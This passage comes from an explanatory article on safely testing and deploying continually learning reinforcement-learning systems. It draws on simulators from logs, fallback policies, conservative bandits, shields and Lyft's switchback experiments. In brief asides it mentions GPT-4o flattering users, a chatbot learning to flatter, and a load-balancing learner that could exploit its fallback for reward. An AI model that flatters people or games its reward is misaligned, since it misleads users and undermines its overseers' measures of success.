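A correct map of the grid isn't always enough either. In another test, Tang and colleagues added to each observation a counter that, like a clock, advanced by one at every step and returned to zero after 32. Sorting records by cell alone let the counter jump from 1 to 20 in a single step, and the simulated learning curve was wrong. They fixed this by drawing the counter's movements from a separate queue, but they had to know in advance which part of the observation was the counter and how rewards depended on each part. An engineer who groups a shop's records by customer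 type could make the same mistake by ignoring the time of day.

Tang and colleagues presented these small experiments as a workshop poster and described them as preliminary. The experiments are good evidence that grouping observations can make replay practical in a simple environment, but weak evidence about a ride-hailing market.

### Learned models that don't run out of data

Another approach is to train a model of the environment on the log and let the learner interact with it. The model can generate an outcome for any action, so the simulation can run indefinitely, but its errors are hard to see. Mandel and colleagues built a model from 100 records of a small test problem with six actions. Its estimates were fairly accurate at first, but then greatly overstated how fast the learner would improve. If the log contained only one outcome for an action, the model treated that outcome as certain.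 Rejection sampling gave much more accurate estimates and stopped when it ran out of records.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, worked out how far such errors can grow. They use a learned model to choose a learner's settings, such as how fast it updates. If V is the learner's expected total reward over T steps in reality and V̂ is the model's estimate, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_r × T + ε_p × r_max × T² / 2

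Here ε_r is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, ε_p is its largest total error in the probabilities of the next state, and r_max is the largest possible reward.

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly, r_max is 1 and ε_p is 0.001. Over 100 steps, the estimate of total reward can be off by at most 5 out of a possible 100. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is 500 out of 1,000, and by 2,000 steps the bound guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out. But learners often train for many thousands of steps, so a model that makes good short-term predictions may still be a poor test of learning.

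Zhao and colleagues therefore built a model that chains together real records. Given a state and action, it finds the most similar records in the log, picks one at random and returns its outcome. It can reuse records, so it never runs out of them, and every state it returns comes from the log. If nothing in the log is similar enough, it ends the episode with the worst total reward in the log.

In two simulated control problems, settings chosen with this nearest-neighbour model were about as good as those found by testing in the environment itself, even though the model used logs of only 5,000 steps. Settings chosen with neural-network models were often poor. After collecting the log, the researchers also changed one environment by doubling the length and mass of one part of a swinging arm. A learner that used the chosen settings still did better than policies trained beforehand and frozen.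 This suggests a simulation can sometimes help engineers choose an adaptable learner even if it can't predict how that learner will perform after a change.

### Follow-up work and use in practice

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the first industrial test of these models. It used a week of sensor readings from a water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada. Neural-network models tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. Nearest-neighbour models ran for 30,000 steps and produced realistic readings for membrane pressure, though they were less accurate for other sensors. They also generally ranked the learner's possible update speeds correctly.

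The learner only predicted future readings and didn't control the plant, so it couldn't lead the plant into unfamiliar conditions. The researchers could also check its predictions reliably by playing it the later readings in order. This realistically tested whether a simulation can stay stable on messy data, but not whether it can predict the effects of a learner's actions, which is harder.

A simulator fitted to a small log can also mislead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing whichever learner does best in one fitted simulator ignores how uncertain that simulator is. They make the same criticism of replay methods such as rejection sampling.

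Their main example is a choice between two options with noisy rewards. The engineers must use 25 records to decide how much a learner should explore over the next 5,000 rounds. If the better option looks obvious by luck, the simulator will favour a learner that explores too little, which usually leads to more loss than exploring too much. Guo and colleagues prove that, for two standard learners, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if exploration is at or above a critical level. At half that level, the loss eventually grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds lead to about ten times the loss.

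They recommend building many simulators from resampled versions of the log and choosing the learner with the best average result. In their example, this reduced the variance of the loss from 1,137 to 573 for one learner and from 869 to 363 for the other. In tests with simulated robots, the average success score rose in all six comparisons, but only by 0.005 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the gains were statistically significant. The method is a sensible precaution when the log is small, but it can't do much about situations missing from the log, because they are missing from every resampled version too.

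Researchers have used simulators to design learners for real people. Guo and colleagues give the educational game and Oralytics, a mobile health trial, as examples. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes several other health studies whose designers used earlier data and expert knowledge to build simulators for individual participants. It also describes a plan to update such simulators after each study and use them to choose the learner for the next one. But it finds that the field lacks benchmarks and practical guidelines, and has little systematic understanding of how well these methods work when the population or the available actions change.

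There seems to be no published account of a company using Tang and colleagues' method to approve a live learner. Normal practice is probably closer to Facebook's notification platform, which, as Rawat describes it, scores each retrained policy separately and doesn't simulate the learner.

### Missing situations, changed behaviour and rare disasters

No simulator can learn from the log what happens in a situation the log doesn't contain. Rejection sampling stops when it reaches one, and the empty queue shows engineers where they need more data. Zhao and colleagues' model assumes the worst outcome, so it can underrate a learner that tries something harmless. A neural network produces a guess that may look no different from its well-supported predictions.

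People may also change their behavior in response to the learner. Most of these simulators assume that a given action in a given state always has the same outcome probabilities. Suppose the shop's learner finds that a discount wins back customers who leave without paying for the items in their basket. In a simulation based on last year's log, the discount would keep working, but real customers might find out and start abandoning their baskets to get it. A simulator also treats the recorded reward as a correct measure of success, so it would probably not have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

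Rare disasters are especially hard to simulate because a good logging policy avoids them. Zhao and colleagues showed this with a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. A log from a nearly perfect controller contained so few failures that the model never simulated dropping the pole. Most learner settings therefore looked excellent, but the ones selected did badly in the real environment. A log from a random controller included many failures but no long periods of balance. The settings selected using that log were better but still performed poorly.

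A long simulation without a disaster is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 80,000 independent steps pass without one, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3 in 80,000, or one in 27,000 steps. Rerunning the simulation on a reshuffled copy of the log adds little evidence, because the records are the same. At 12 million decisions an hour, the rate of the invented bidding platform described earlier, that limit would still allow 450 disasters an hour.

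## Load balancers and cloud servers: learning live with a fallback policy

A simulation can't rule out every bad update, so a company that wants its agent to learn live also needs a way to limit the damage from one. It can let the agent make decisions while conditions are good and switch to a fallback policy when they aren't. This arrangement suits computer systems because engineers usually have a simple rule that works tolerably well, and they can detect trouble within milliseconds.

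Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) call the arrangement "training wheels" in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*. They tested it on a simulated load balancer, a program that shares incoming requests among servers.

### What the load balancer decides

The simulation has ten servers of different speeds, each with its own queue. For each request, the agent picks a server and one of seven timeouts, from 5 to 50 milliseconds. If the server hasn't answered before the timeout, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server, and the user gets whichever answer comes first. Copies help when traffic is light, because another server can answer a request that is stuck behind a slow one, but when traffic is heavy they lengthen the queues and can overwhelm the servers.

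The reward for each step is

r = −(time since the last decision) × (number of unfinished requests)

If 20 requests are unfinished for 3 milliseconds, the reward is −60. These penalties add up to the total time that requests spend waiting, so the agent gets more reward by answering them faster. Each choice also affects the queues that later requests join, so the problem is not a contextual bandit.

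### When the fallback takes over

The system is in danger when requests arrive faster than the servers can clear them. The agent can't observe that directly, so Mao and colleagues use queue length as a warning sign and treat the system as unsafe once any queue reaches 100 requests. The fallback policy then sends each new request to the shortest queue, without duplicating it, and stays in control until every queue is empty. This works as long as total traffic is within the servers' combined capacity, since no choice of queue will help when traffic exceeds it.

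Early in training, the fallback performs much better than the learner's near-random choices, so the learner could improve its reward by quickly filling a queue and letting the fallback take over. To prevent this, the researchers subtract an extra 500 points for every unit of time the fallback is active, the same penalty as for 500 more unfinished requests. They leave the fallback's decisions out of the training data because their training method needs on-policy data.

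They also make the learner explore more when the fallback starts taking over repeatedly after a quiet period of 500,000 decisions, because that suggests the workload has changed. The extra exploration then fades over as many as 100,000 decisions.

### What happened when the workload changed

The researchers made three sudden changes to the workload while the agent kept learning. They increased the proportion of small requests, then doubled the request rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds. Each time, the old policy soon pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. While the agent adapted, the longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below the 100-millisecond target. An agent without the fallback collapsed within the first 1% of the experiment, as its queues grew without limit.

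The adapted policies also cut response times by 9.8% on the first workload and 11.5% on the third, compared with the best fixed rule for each. No fixed rule did well on both.

This is good evidence that a fallback can make live learning practical when mistakes are quick to detect and reverse. But a limit of 100 didn't keep queues below 100, so engineers should set the trigger well below the level that would cause real harm. Mao and colleagues overstate their result when they say the learner never performs worse than the fallback, because users wait longer while a queue builds up. They acknowledge that some systems, such as self-driving cars, have no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe.

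### Handing back control before performance drops

A long queue appears only after something has gone wrong. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for earlier warnings in video streaming. The agent, Pensieve, chooses the resolution of each four-second video segment. Its reward rises with picture quality and falls with pauses and abrupt changes in resolution. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the viewer's device has already downloaded.

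Pensieve learned offline and did not update during the test, so the study is about triggers, not live learning. The researchers used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four synthetic. They trained on each set and tested on the other five, which gave 30 mismatched pairs. In these tests, Pensieve usually did worse than the fallback and sometimes worse than choosing resolutions at random.

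| Signal for handing back control | How it works | Result on the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Recent network speeds look unlike the training data three times in a row | Best average and best worst case |
| Disagreeing value estimates | Five neural networks disagree about future reward | Highest best case, but a lower average and worst case than the first signal |
| Disagreeing agents | Five separately trained agents prefer different resolutions | Slightly the best median, but an average below random choice |

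All three improved on Pensieve alone in the average, median and worst case. The first signal was the most cautious and could switch to the fallback even where Pensieve would have performed adequately. The second could leave Pensieve in control of an unfamiliar network if the value estimates agreed, which sometimes improved performance.

The third signal missed some very bad cases. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies, and so disagreed even on familiar networks. The researchers had set all three triggers to give the same performance on familiar networks, so the third would have had to tolerate a lot of disagreement.

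The unfamiliar-input signal is probably also the easiest to use with a live learner. Its detector took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each extra agent. But engineers would have to choose the detector's reference data carefully, because if they kept adding recent data, conditions in which the learner was failing would gradually look familiar.

### Daily retraining on biased data

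A fallback doesn't help much if a policy gradually gets worse without triggering it. This can happen when the policy's choices determine which outcomes it can learn from, as Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues found in *Sayer* (2021) using data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

One example is a program that decides how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. It can wait from one to ten minutes, and a reboot takes about ten more. If the program reboots after three minutes, there is no way to tell whether the machine would have recovered in the fourth. But if the machine recovers after two minutes, the downtime for every possible wait can be calculated.

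Suppose 600 of 1,000 unresponsive machines recover after two minutes and the other 400 never recover. The program waits three minutes before rebooting a machine 90% of the time, and ten minutes otherwise. Engineers want to know whether waiting six minutes would be better. They know what a six-minute wait would have done for all 600 machines that recovered, but for only about 40 of those that didn't, because the program rebooted the rest after three minutes.

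- **Simple average of known outcomes:** (600 × 2 + 40 × 16) / 640 = 2.9 minutes of downtime
- **True average:** (600 × 2 + 400 × 16) / 1,000 = 7.6 minutes

Waiting three minutes actually loses 6.4 minutes on average, so the simple average makes a worse policy look much better. If the program switches to six minutes, the mistake will show up in the new data, and the next retraining may reverse it. A policy retrained this way can swing back and forth even if the machines never change.

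Lécuyer and colleagues correct the bias by exploring and reweighting. Their method, Sayer, takes the longest wait on a random 10% of decisions, since that reveals the most. It then divides each known cost by the probability that the log would have revealed it:

estimated cost = (sum of known costs / probability of knowing them) / number of decisions

In the example, each of the 40 failures has a 10% chance of appearing, so it counts ten times. The estimate becomes (600 × 2 + 40 × 10 × 16) / 1,000, or 7.6 minutes. Off-policy evaluation uses the same idea of reweighting, but this method also uses outcomes that engineers can infer for choices the program didn't make.

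The researchers tested Sayer on 13,500 real failures from a period when Azure always waited ten minutes, so they could calculate the cost of any shorter wait. They retrained each policy on the data it would have collected itself, then tested it on failures after a major software upgrade:

| Policy | Reduction in downtime compared with always waiting ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Retrained with every outcome known | 15.5% |
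| Retrained with Sayer | 14.7% |
| Trained once and then frozen | 8.6% |
| Retrained without reweighting | Close to zero |

Retraining therefore helped a lot when the engineers corrected the bias, but without the correction it was worse than leaving the policy alone. More data wouldn't have solved the problem. In a separate comparison, the estimate of one policy's cost from biased data was off by 9%, no matter how many records the researchers used.

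A second test used a prototype on Azure. When a customer asks for several virtual machines, the prototype creates a few extra and hands over whichever are ready first. The researchers replayed customers' past requests and randomly assigned each one to Azure's default rule, a policy trained with Sayer, or one trained without reweighting. They retrained both learned policies every 24 hours on the previous week's data. The two performed equally well at first, but the performance of the one without reweighting became uneven, while Sayer's policy consistently performed best.

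Sayer assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next, which would be false for Mao's load balancer, where every choice changes a queue. Sayer also assumes that the outcomes it infers don't depend on the choice the program actually made. The researchers tested the second assumption by sending 1,000 requests of random sizes and found that asking for more machines didn't noticeably delay the first ones.

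### Conservative bandits: staying close to a baseline

These experiments show what happened under particular conditions. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it applies only if certain assumptions are true.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue while it experiments. If μ_0 is the average reward of the company's default option and μ(I_s) is the average reward of the option chosen at step s, their algorithm ensures that

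μ(I_1) + … + μ(I_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ_0 × t

at every step t, with probability at least 1 − δ. The company chooses α, the share of reward it is willing to lose, and δ, the acceptable chance of breaking the limit.

The algorithm treats the surplus over this minimum as a budget. Before trying another option, it calculates the budget using the lowest plausible reward for everything it has tried, and goes ahead only if the budget would stay at or above zero. Otherwise it uses the default. If the headline site's default is headline A, with a known 5% click rate, and α is 10%, every visitor who sees A adds 0.005 clicks to the budget. Showing an untested headline B could reduce the budget by 0.045 clicks, so the site has to show A nine times before it can try B once. The restriction loosens as evidence accumulates that B is good.

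This caution makes learning slower. The extra loss is roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss about doubles it.

The guarantee covers the total since the start, which may not be what a company needs. After a million visitors have seen A, the budget is 5,000 clicks. The site could then show about 111,000 visitors in a row a headline that nobody clicks without breaking the limit. An operator worried about a bad hour would need a separate hourly limit.

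The proof also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. Suppose breaking news raises A's click rate to 8% while the site is mostly showing B, which stays at 6%. The site now needs 7.2% to keep its promise, but the algorithm still uses the old minimum of 4.5%, so it records a growing surplus while the site falls further behind. Wu and colleagues have a version in which the other options' rewards can change in any way, but the default's reward must still be fixed. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019), which extends the idea to choosing several options at once, also assumes a fixed baseline and leaves a changing one for future work.

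### Safe policy improvement: changing only with high confidence

Conservative bandits limit the total loss from exploration. Safe policy improvement instead limits the chance of replacing a policy with a worse one, using confidence bounds like those in a release test. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a simple version, in which the agent adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

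Some methods allow a small loss. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) limits how far a new policy can move from the old one where data are scarce. If γ is the weight given to reward one step later, V_max is the largest possible total reward and ε sets the permitted movement, then with probability at least 1 − δ

new policy's value ≥ old policy's value − ε × V_max / (1 − γ)

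With γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 100 × ε × V_max. Keeping it below 1% of V_max requires an ε below 0.0001, which leaves little room for change unless there is plenty of data.

The theorem also requires the new policy to perform better than the old one in a model fitted to the data. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that the original algorithms don't ensure this. Their designers relied instead on an assumption about how uncertainty carries over from one step to the next, which the paper shows doesn't hold in general. It proposes revised algorithms that meet the theorem's requirement. Engineers relying on a guarantee should therefore check that their algorithm satisfies the conditions of the proof.

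Even a correct test on past data can fail if the environment changes before the new policy goes live. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) tried to guarantee that a new policy would perform at least as well as a trusted one at a chosen future time. This is impossible if the environment can change arbitrarily, because past data would then be useless for predicting the future, so they assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their method estimates how both policies would have performed in the past, extends the trends, and switches only if the lower bound on the new policy's predicted performance is above the upper bound on the trusted policy's.

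They tested it on a simulated recommender whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The target was to run a worse policy than the trusted one no more than 5% of the time:

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Test that forecasts the trend | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast with no test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

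The ordinary test failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made the performance estimates noisier, so fewer new policies passed. The forecasting test was close to its target. Whenever conditions were changing, its average improvement over the trusted policy was more than double the ordinary test's.

Chandak and colleagues warn that their method isn't reliable when performance jumps suddenly, as it would after any of the three changes to Mao's load balancer. The method also assumes that the agent's own actions don't cause the change, which would rule out a recommender that alters its users' tastes.

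### Shields: blocking unsafe actions

A shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, whatever the learner has learned. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the outflow stops, opening the valve could add six litres before it can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

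A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. If the shield replaces actions, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay in place permanently. The headline site's equivalent of a shield is the editor's approved list.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system will never break its safety rules as long as the environment stays within the limits built into the shield. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so a shield is especially useful for a policy that keeps changing. But if a pressure surge raises the inflow beyond those limits, to three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the total to 102. A shield also enforces only the rules engineers have written down, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from learning to flatter people unless the engineers had found a way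 to define flattery.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that adapts to hidden conditions such as friction. It infers them from recent movements, predicts the result of each action, and adds a safety margin based on recent errors. In simulated robot tasks, it had fewer safety violations than other methods, including under conditions absent from training. The bound on violations depends on how accurate the predictions are, so it is likely to be weakest when conditions are most unfamiliar.

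*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) limits the total probability of a safety failure during a run. Each time the shield updates its estimates, it uses up part of that limit, and once none is left, the estimates stay fixed. The risks add up if the system restarts many times. At 0.1% per run, the combined limit reaches 100% after 1,000 runs and no longer guarantees anything.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that learns the probability of each outcome while the agent explores. Suppose an action's estimated chance of causing harm is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, but the agent may then never collect the data needed to show that it is safe. An optimistic shield allows the action despite the risk.

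Their method requires engineers to know every possible outcome in advance and assumes that their probabilities don't change. If an action has caused harm in 1% of 10,000 trials and its true rate suddenly rises to 10%, the combined estimate after another 1,000 trials will be only about 1.8%. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 2.1%, so even a shield that used this higher figure would keep allowing the action under a 5% limit.

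## Lyft's self-updating ride matching

A load balancer can usually recover quickly from bad choices, but a ride-hailing market reacts more slowly because every match moves a driver to a different part of the city, which may not be near the next rider. Lyft let its matching program learn live, and Azagirre and colleagues explain how the program worked and how the company tested it.

### The matching problem

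The obvious rule, sending the nearest available driver, works badly when drivers are scarce because the nearest one may be far away. Drivers then spend more of their time reaching riders, which leaves fewer of them available and makes the next pickup longer still.

Lyft instead collects unmatched requests and available drivers every few seconds and matches them as a batch. Suppose Rider 1 is two minutes from Driver B and three from Driver A. A minute later Rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. The nearest-driver rule has already sent B to Rider 1, so A must pick up Rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Waiting for both requests and sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 takes eight.

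For each batch, a standard optimisation program chooses the matches that maximise

sum of w_ij × a_ij

Here a_ij is 1 if rider i gets driver j and 0 otherwise, and the weight w_ij measures how good that match would be. No rider or driver can be matched more than once. Most of Lyft's earlier improvements to matching came from choosing better weights, or better filters for deciding which pairs to consider. Lyft then had the learner set the weights.

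### How the driver values update

The learner estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of being there at that time is $225.

A trip's weight is its fare plus the change in the driver's value:

w = r + γ^d V(s') − V(s)

V(s) is the driver's value now, V(s') is the value at the destination, r is the fare and d is the length of the trip. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later earnings count for less. Suppose a driver's current value is 100. One trip pays 20 and ends where her discounted value will be 104.5, so its weight is 24.5. Another pays 25 but ends in a quiet suburb where her discounted value will be 90, so its weight is 15. The program ranks the first trip higher despite its lower fare. Lyft also allows for cancellations,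 and a 10% chance of one would reduce the first weight to 22.05.

The learner repeats two steps:

1. Calculate the weights from the current driver values and solve the matching problem.
2. Use the outcomes to update the values, then start again with the next batch.

The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s') − V(s))

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. If α is 0.1 and the driver takes the first trip, the value of her starting point becomes

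100 + 0.1 × (20 + 104.5 − 100) = 102.45

A driver who gets no trip earns nothing during the four-second cycle, which slightly lowers the value of that location. If four seconds of discounting takes off 0.1%, one idle driver lowers a value of 100 to 99.99 in one cycle. Ten drivers idle there for an hour would lower it to about 41. The learner can therefore correct an overvalued area, because the area attracts too many drivers and their idle time lowers its value.

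The values can also respond to unusual conditions. On New Year's Eve in Miami, demand rose while drivers were in short supply, and the driver values climbed above the previous week's levels. They fell back to around those levels a few days later.

Azagirre and colleagues don't describe any deliberate exploration. The learner may not need much, because riders' trips take drivers all over the city, including to areas it undervalues. But it can still learn too little about an area if it rarely accepts trips there.

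### What limits the learner

The learner changes only the weights. However wrong its values are, the optimiser won't assign one driver to two riders, and if a filter excludes drivers more than 20 minutes away, no weight can make one of them eligible.

Lyft also kept the value function simple enough to read. It is a weighted sum:

V(s) ≈ sum of w_s(k) × v(k)

Each k is a feature such as a map square, a time of day or a vehicle type. The learner updates the feature values v(k), but engineers fix the weights w_s(k) in advance. For map squares, the weight depends on how close the driver is to the centre. If a driver is 100 metres from the centre of a square worth 120 and 300 metres from the centre of one worth 80, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the driver's value is 110. An engineer can plot the squares' values on a map and check whether they make sense. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledged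 that deep neural networks are well suited to such a complicated problem, but rejected them as "not transparent enough to be used in real time" in such a critical system.

No formal proof covers this learner. It adapts value iteration, a standard method that assumes the probabilities of each outcome are known and fixed. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of a ride-hailing market. They describe no cap on the values and no automatic fallback policy.

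The design choices therefore support part of the safety argument. They usually limit the harm from one bad match to a few lost minutes or a lost fare, and they make strange values easier to spot, but they don't prevent a large number of poor matches. If the learner persistently undervalued one neighbourhood, riders heading there could wait longest whenever drivers were scarce, even though each match would look legitimate. An early version recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases because it ignored some of the complexities of Lyft's market. Lyft needed live tests to show that the final version worked well overall.

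### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

An A/B test assumes that the treatment one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that dispatching violates it, because each assignment changes where drivers will be for later riders.

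Suppose 120 riders compete for 100 drivers, and Lyft uses the new algorithm for half of the riders. If it secures drivers for 55 of its 60 riders, only 45 drivers are left for the other group. The test shows a 22% improvement, but the total number of rides is still 100.

The test can also miss a real improvement. Azagirre and colleagues point out that a better algorithm would spread drivers more evenly around the city, which would help both groups. If each group then got 52 rides, the test would show no difference even though total rides had risen by 4%.

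Ride-hailing companies avoid this interference by running switchback experiments, which treat a whole city as one unit and switch the new algorithm on and off for everyone. According to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), the design was first used in agriculture and medicine.

### How Lyft's switchback worked

Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the design with one-hour blocks. A random draw decides whether the learner is on or off in the first hour, and the second hour gets the opposite setting. A new draw decides the third hour, and so on. The following week reverses every setting, so that each hour of the week appears once with the learner and once without it. One region's schedule might begin like this:

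| Hour | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, midnight | Off (random) | On |
| Monday, 1 am | On | Off |
| Monday, 2 am | On (random) | Off |
| Monday, 3 am | Off | On |

Each region switched between the two algorithms on its own random schedule. Lyft discarded data from just before and after each switch, when the effects of the algorithms overlapped.

One-hour blocks were much too short for the learner. Most of the market's metrics took two to three hours to settle after Lyft switched the learner on, because it can move drivers only by giving them trips that riders have requested. It may correctly estimate that downtown needs more drivers, but it can't send them there until a rider requests a trip there.

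A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the learner's full benefit is 10%, builds up evenly over three hours after it is switched on, and fades evenly over three hours after it is switched off. If the settings strictly alternate, the experiment would measure:

| Design | Measured benefit |
|---|---|
| One-hour blocks | 0% |
| Six-hour blocks, keeping all the data | 5% |
| Six-hour blocks, discarding the first three hours | 10% |

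With one-hour blocks, the benefit rises during each "on" hour and falls by the same amount during each "off" hour, so the average benefit is the same in both.

Lyft concluded that it needed blocks of more than four hours, which was unusually long for the company. Longer blocks mean fewer comparisons. A week has 168 one-hour blocks but only 28 six-hour blocks, and in this example half of the data from those 28 is thrown away. Lyft ended up switching the learner on and off for a month across all its regions.

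*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyzes this trade-off in a model where the effects of a switch fade exponentially. It shows that the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding data from just after each switch reduces this to a little over four times.

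The best block length depends on how strong the carryover is. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) reports simulations based on 40 days of data from a ride-hailing company. Frequent switching worked best when the new policy had little or no effect, because neighbouring periods are similar and make a good comparison. When the carryover was large, switching once a day was more efficient. A company may not know in advance which case applies, so *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a way to estimate from data how long carryover lasts.

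For a safety case, Lyft's test had two advantages over a test of a frozen policy. It assessed the learning procedure in many cities while the values were changing. It also required Lyft to return to the old matcher repeatedly, which gave the company plenty of practice switching the learner off. But Azagirre and colleagues do not say whether the values kept updating while the learner was off. If they did, the learner was partly learning from the old matcher's decisions, which it would no longer do after a full launch.

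### What the experiment found

With the learner on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% fewer requests, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. These appear to be relative changes, so if Lyft had previously found no driver for 5% of requests, a 13% reduction would bring that to 4.35%. Azagirre and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or confidence intervals.

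Lyft also estimated that the learner would bring in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue from millions of additional rides. This figure comes from Lyft's internal models, which extrapolate the experimental results to a full year, and outsiders can't check it.

The results are good evidence that the learner beat the old matcher in 2021. They may overstate its advantage in normal times, because careful matching matters most when drivers are scarce, as they were while demand recovered from the pandemic. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, one of the learner's designers, also describes testing revised algorithms for more than a year until every metric on the dashboard turned green. Picking the best of many versions favours lucky results, although a month of data from so many cities makes luck a less likely explanation.

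### Does live updating beat weekly updating?

Earlier ride-hailing systems used batch retraining to produce a new value function every week or so. They could also account for a driver's later earnings, but they couldn't respond to an unexpected shortage the same evening.

Lyft compared its learner with a matcher that didn't look ahead, so the measured gain combined the benefits of looking ahead and updating live. Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft's results as evidence for continual learning, but a value function retrained every week might have achieved some, perhaps most, of the same gain.

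DiDi's engineers came closer to testing this. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, compared live and offline value functions in a simulator that used real data from three cities. The table shows the increase in drivers' total income over a matcher that only minimised pickup distance, averaged over three days:

| City | New live learner | Earlier live learner | Trained offline, then fixed |
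|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.28% | 4.02% | 2.94% |
| II | 1.36% | 1.96% | 1.53% |
| III | 4.20% | 2.88% | 3.11% |

The new learner beat the offline version by more than a percentage point in two cities and did slightly worse in the third, City II, where riders cancelled unusually often. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that live learners can make many matches there that end in cancellation, because they have data from only a few trips early in the day. An offline model has already been trained on the usual pattern.

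The DiDi learner handles this by giving its driver values more weight as the day goes on. In City I, the best settings gave driver values 57% of the weight at the start of the day and 99% at the end, and fares the rest. In City II, where early mistakes do more harm, the share rose from 24% to 81%. This is a useful safeguard for any live learner because it limits how much an estimate can affect decisions before much data supports it.

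An earlier DiDi design kept an offline model as an anchor. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Value Function is All You Need*, warn that learning only from live data puts too much emphasis on recent events. At times of day when demand usually shifts, such as the end of the morning rush, their system resets each value to

ω × live value + (1 − ω) × offline value

If ω is 0.7, a live value of 130 and an offline value of 110 give 124. The reset also pulls values that have drifted because of a fault back toward their offline values. The later system dropped the reset, partly because the offline model was difficult to maintain.

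DiDi then tested a limited version of the new learner in five cities for two weeks, alternating with its standard matcher every three hours. Total driver income was more than 1.3% higher with the new learner. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, three-hour blocks would have missed much of the benefit. DiDi's standard matcher also didn't look ahead.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a deep neural network that estimates driver values and is retrained offline every week. Uber monitors the network's accuracy in real time, and the matcher automatically relies on the network less if accuracy drops. In switchback experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber has deployed the system in more than 400 cities and says it is still exploring real-time learning.

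Uber's 2.2% and Lyft's 3% aren't directly comparable, because the companies started from different matchers and tested in different conditions. But Uber's results show that a ride-hailing company can get useful gains without live learning. Lyft let its value estimates change continuously but required a function people could read, while Uber accepted a function that is hard to read but kept it fixed between weekly releases.

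### Trust and other teams

Azagirre and colleagues say repeatedly that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that changes itself. Martin told Kellogg Insight that with reinforcement learning "you give away a lot of control", and that winning support inside the company mattered more than the mathematics. He said the team won that support by talking to the right people and showing them results.

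The learner also made other teams' experiments harder to interpret. Pricing experiments are especially affected, because fares are the learner's reward. If the pricing team raises fares on alternate days, driver values will rise on those days and may stay high for a while after fares come down. The days with normal fares are then no longer a clean comparison. DiDi's learner uses a running average of fares in each area, which reduces the effect of temporary promotions but doesn't remove it.

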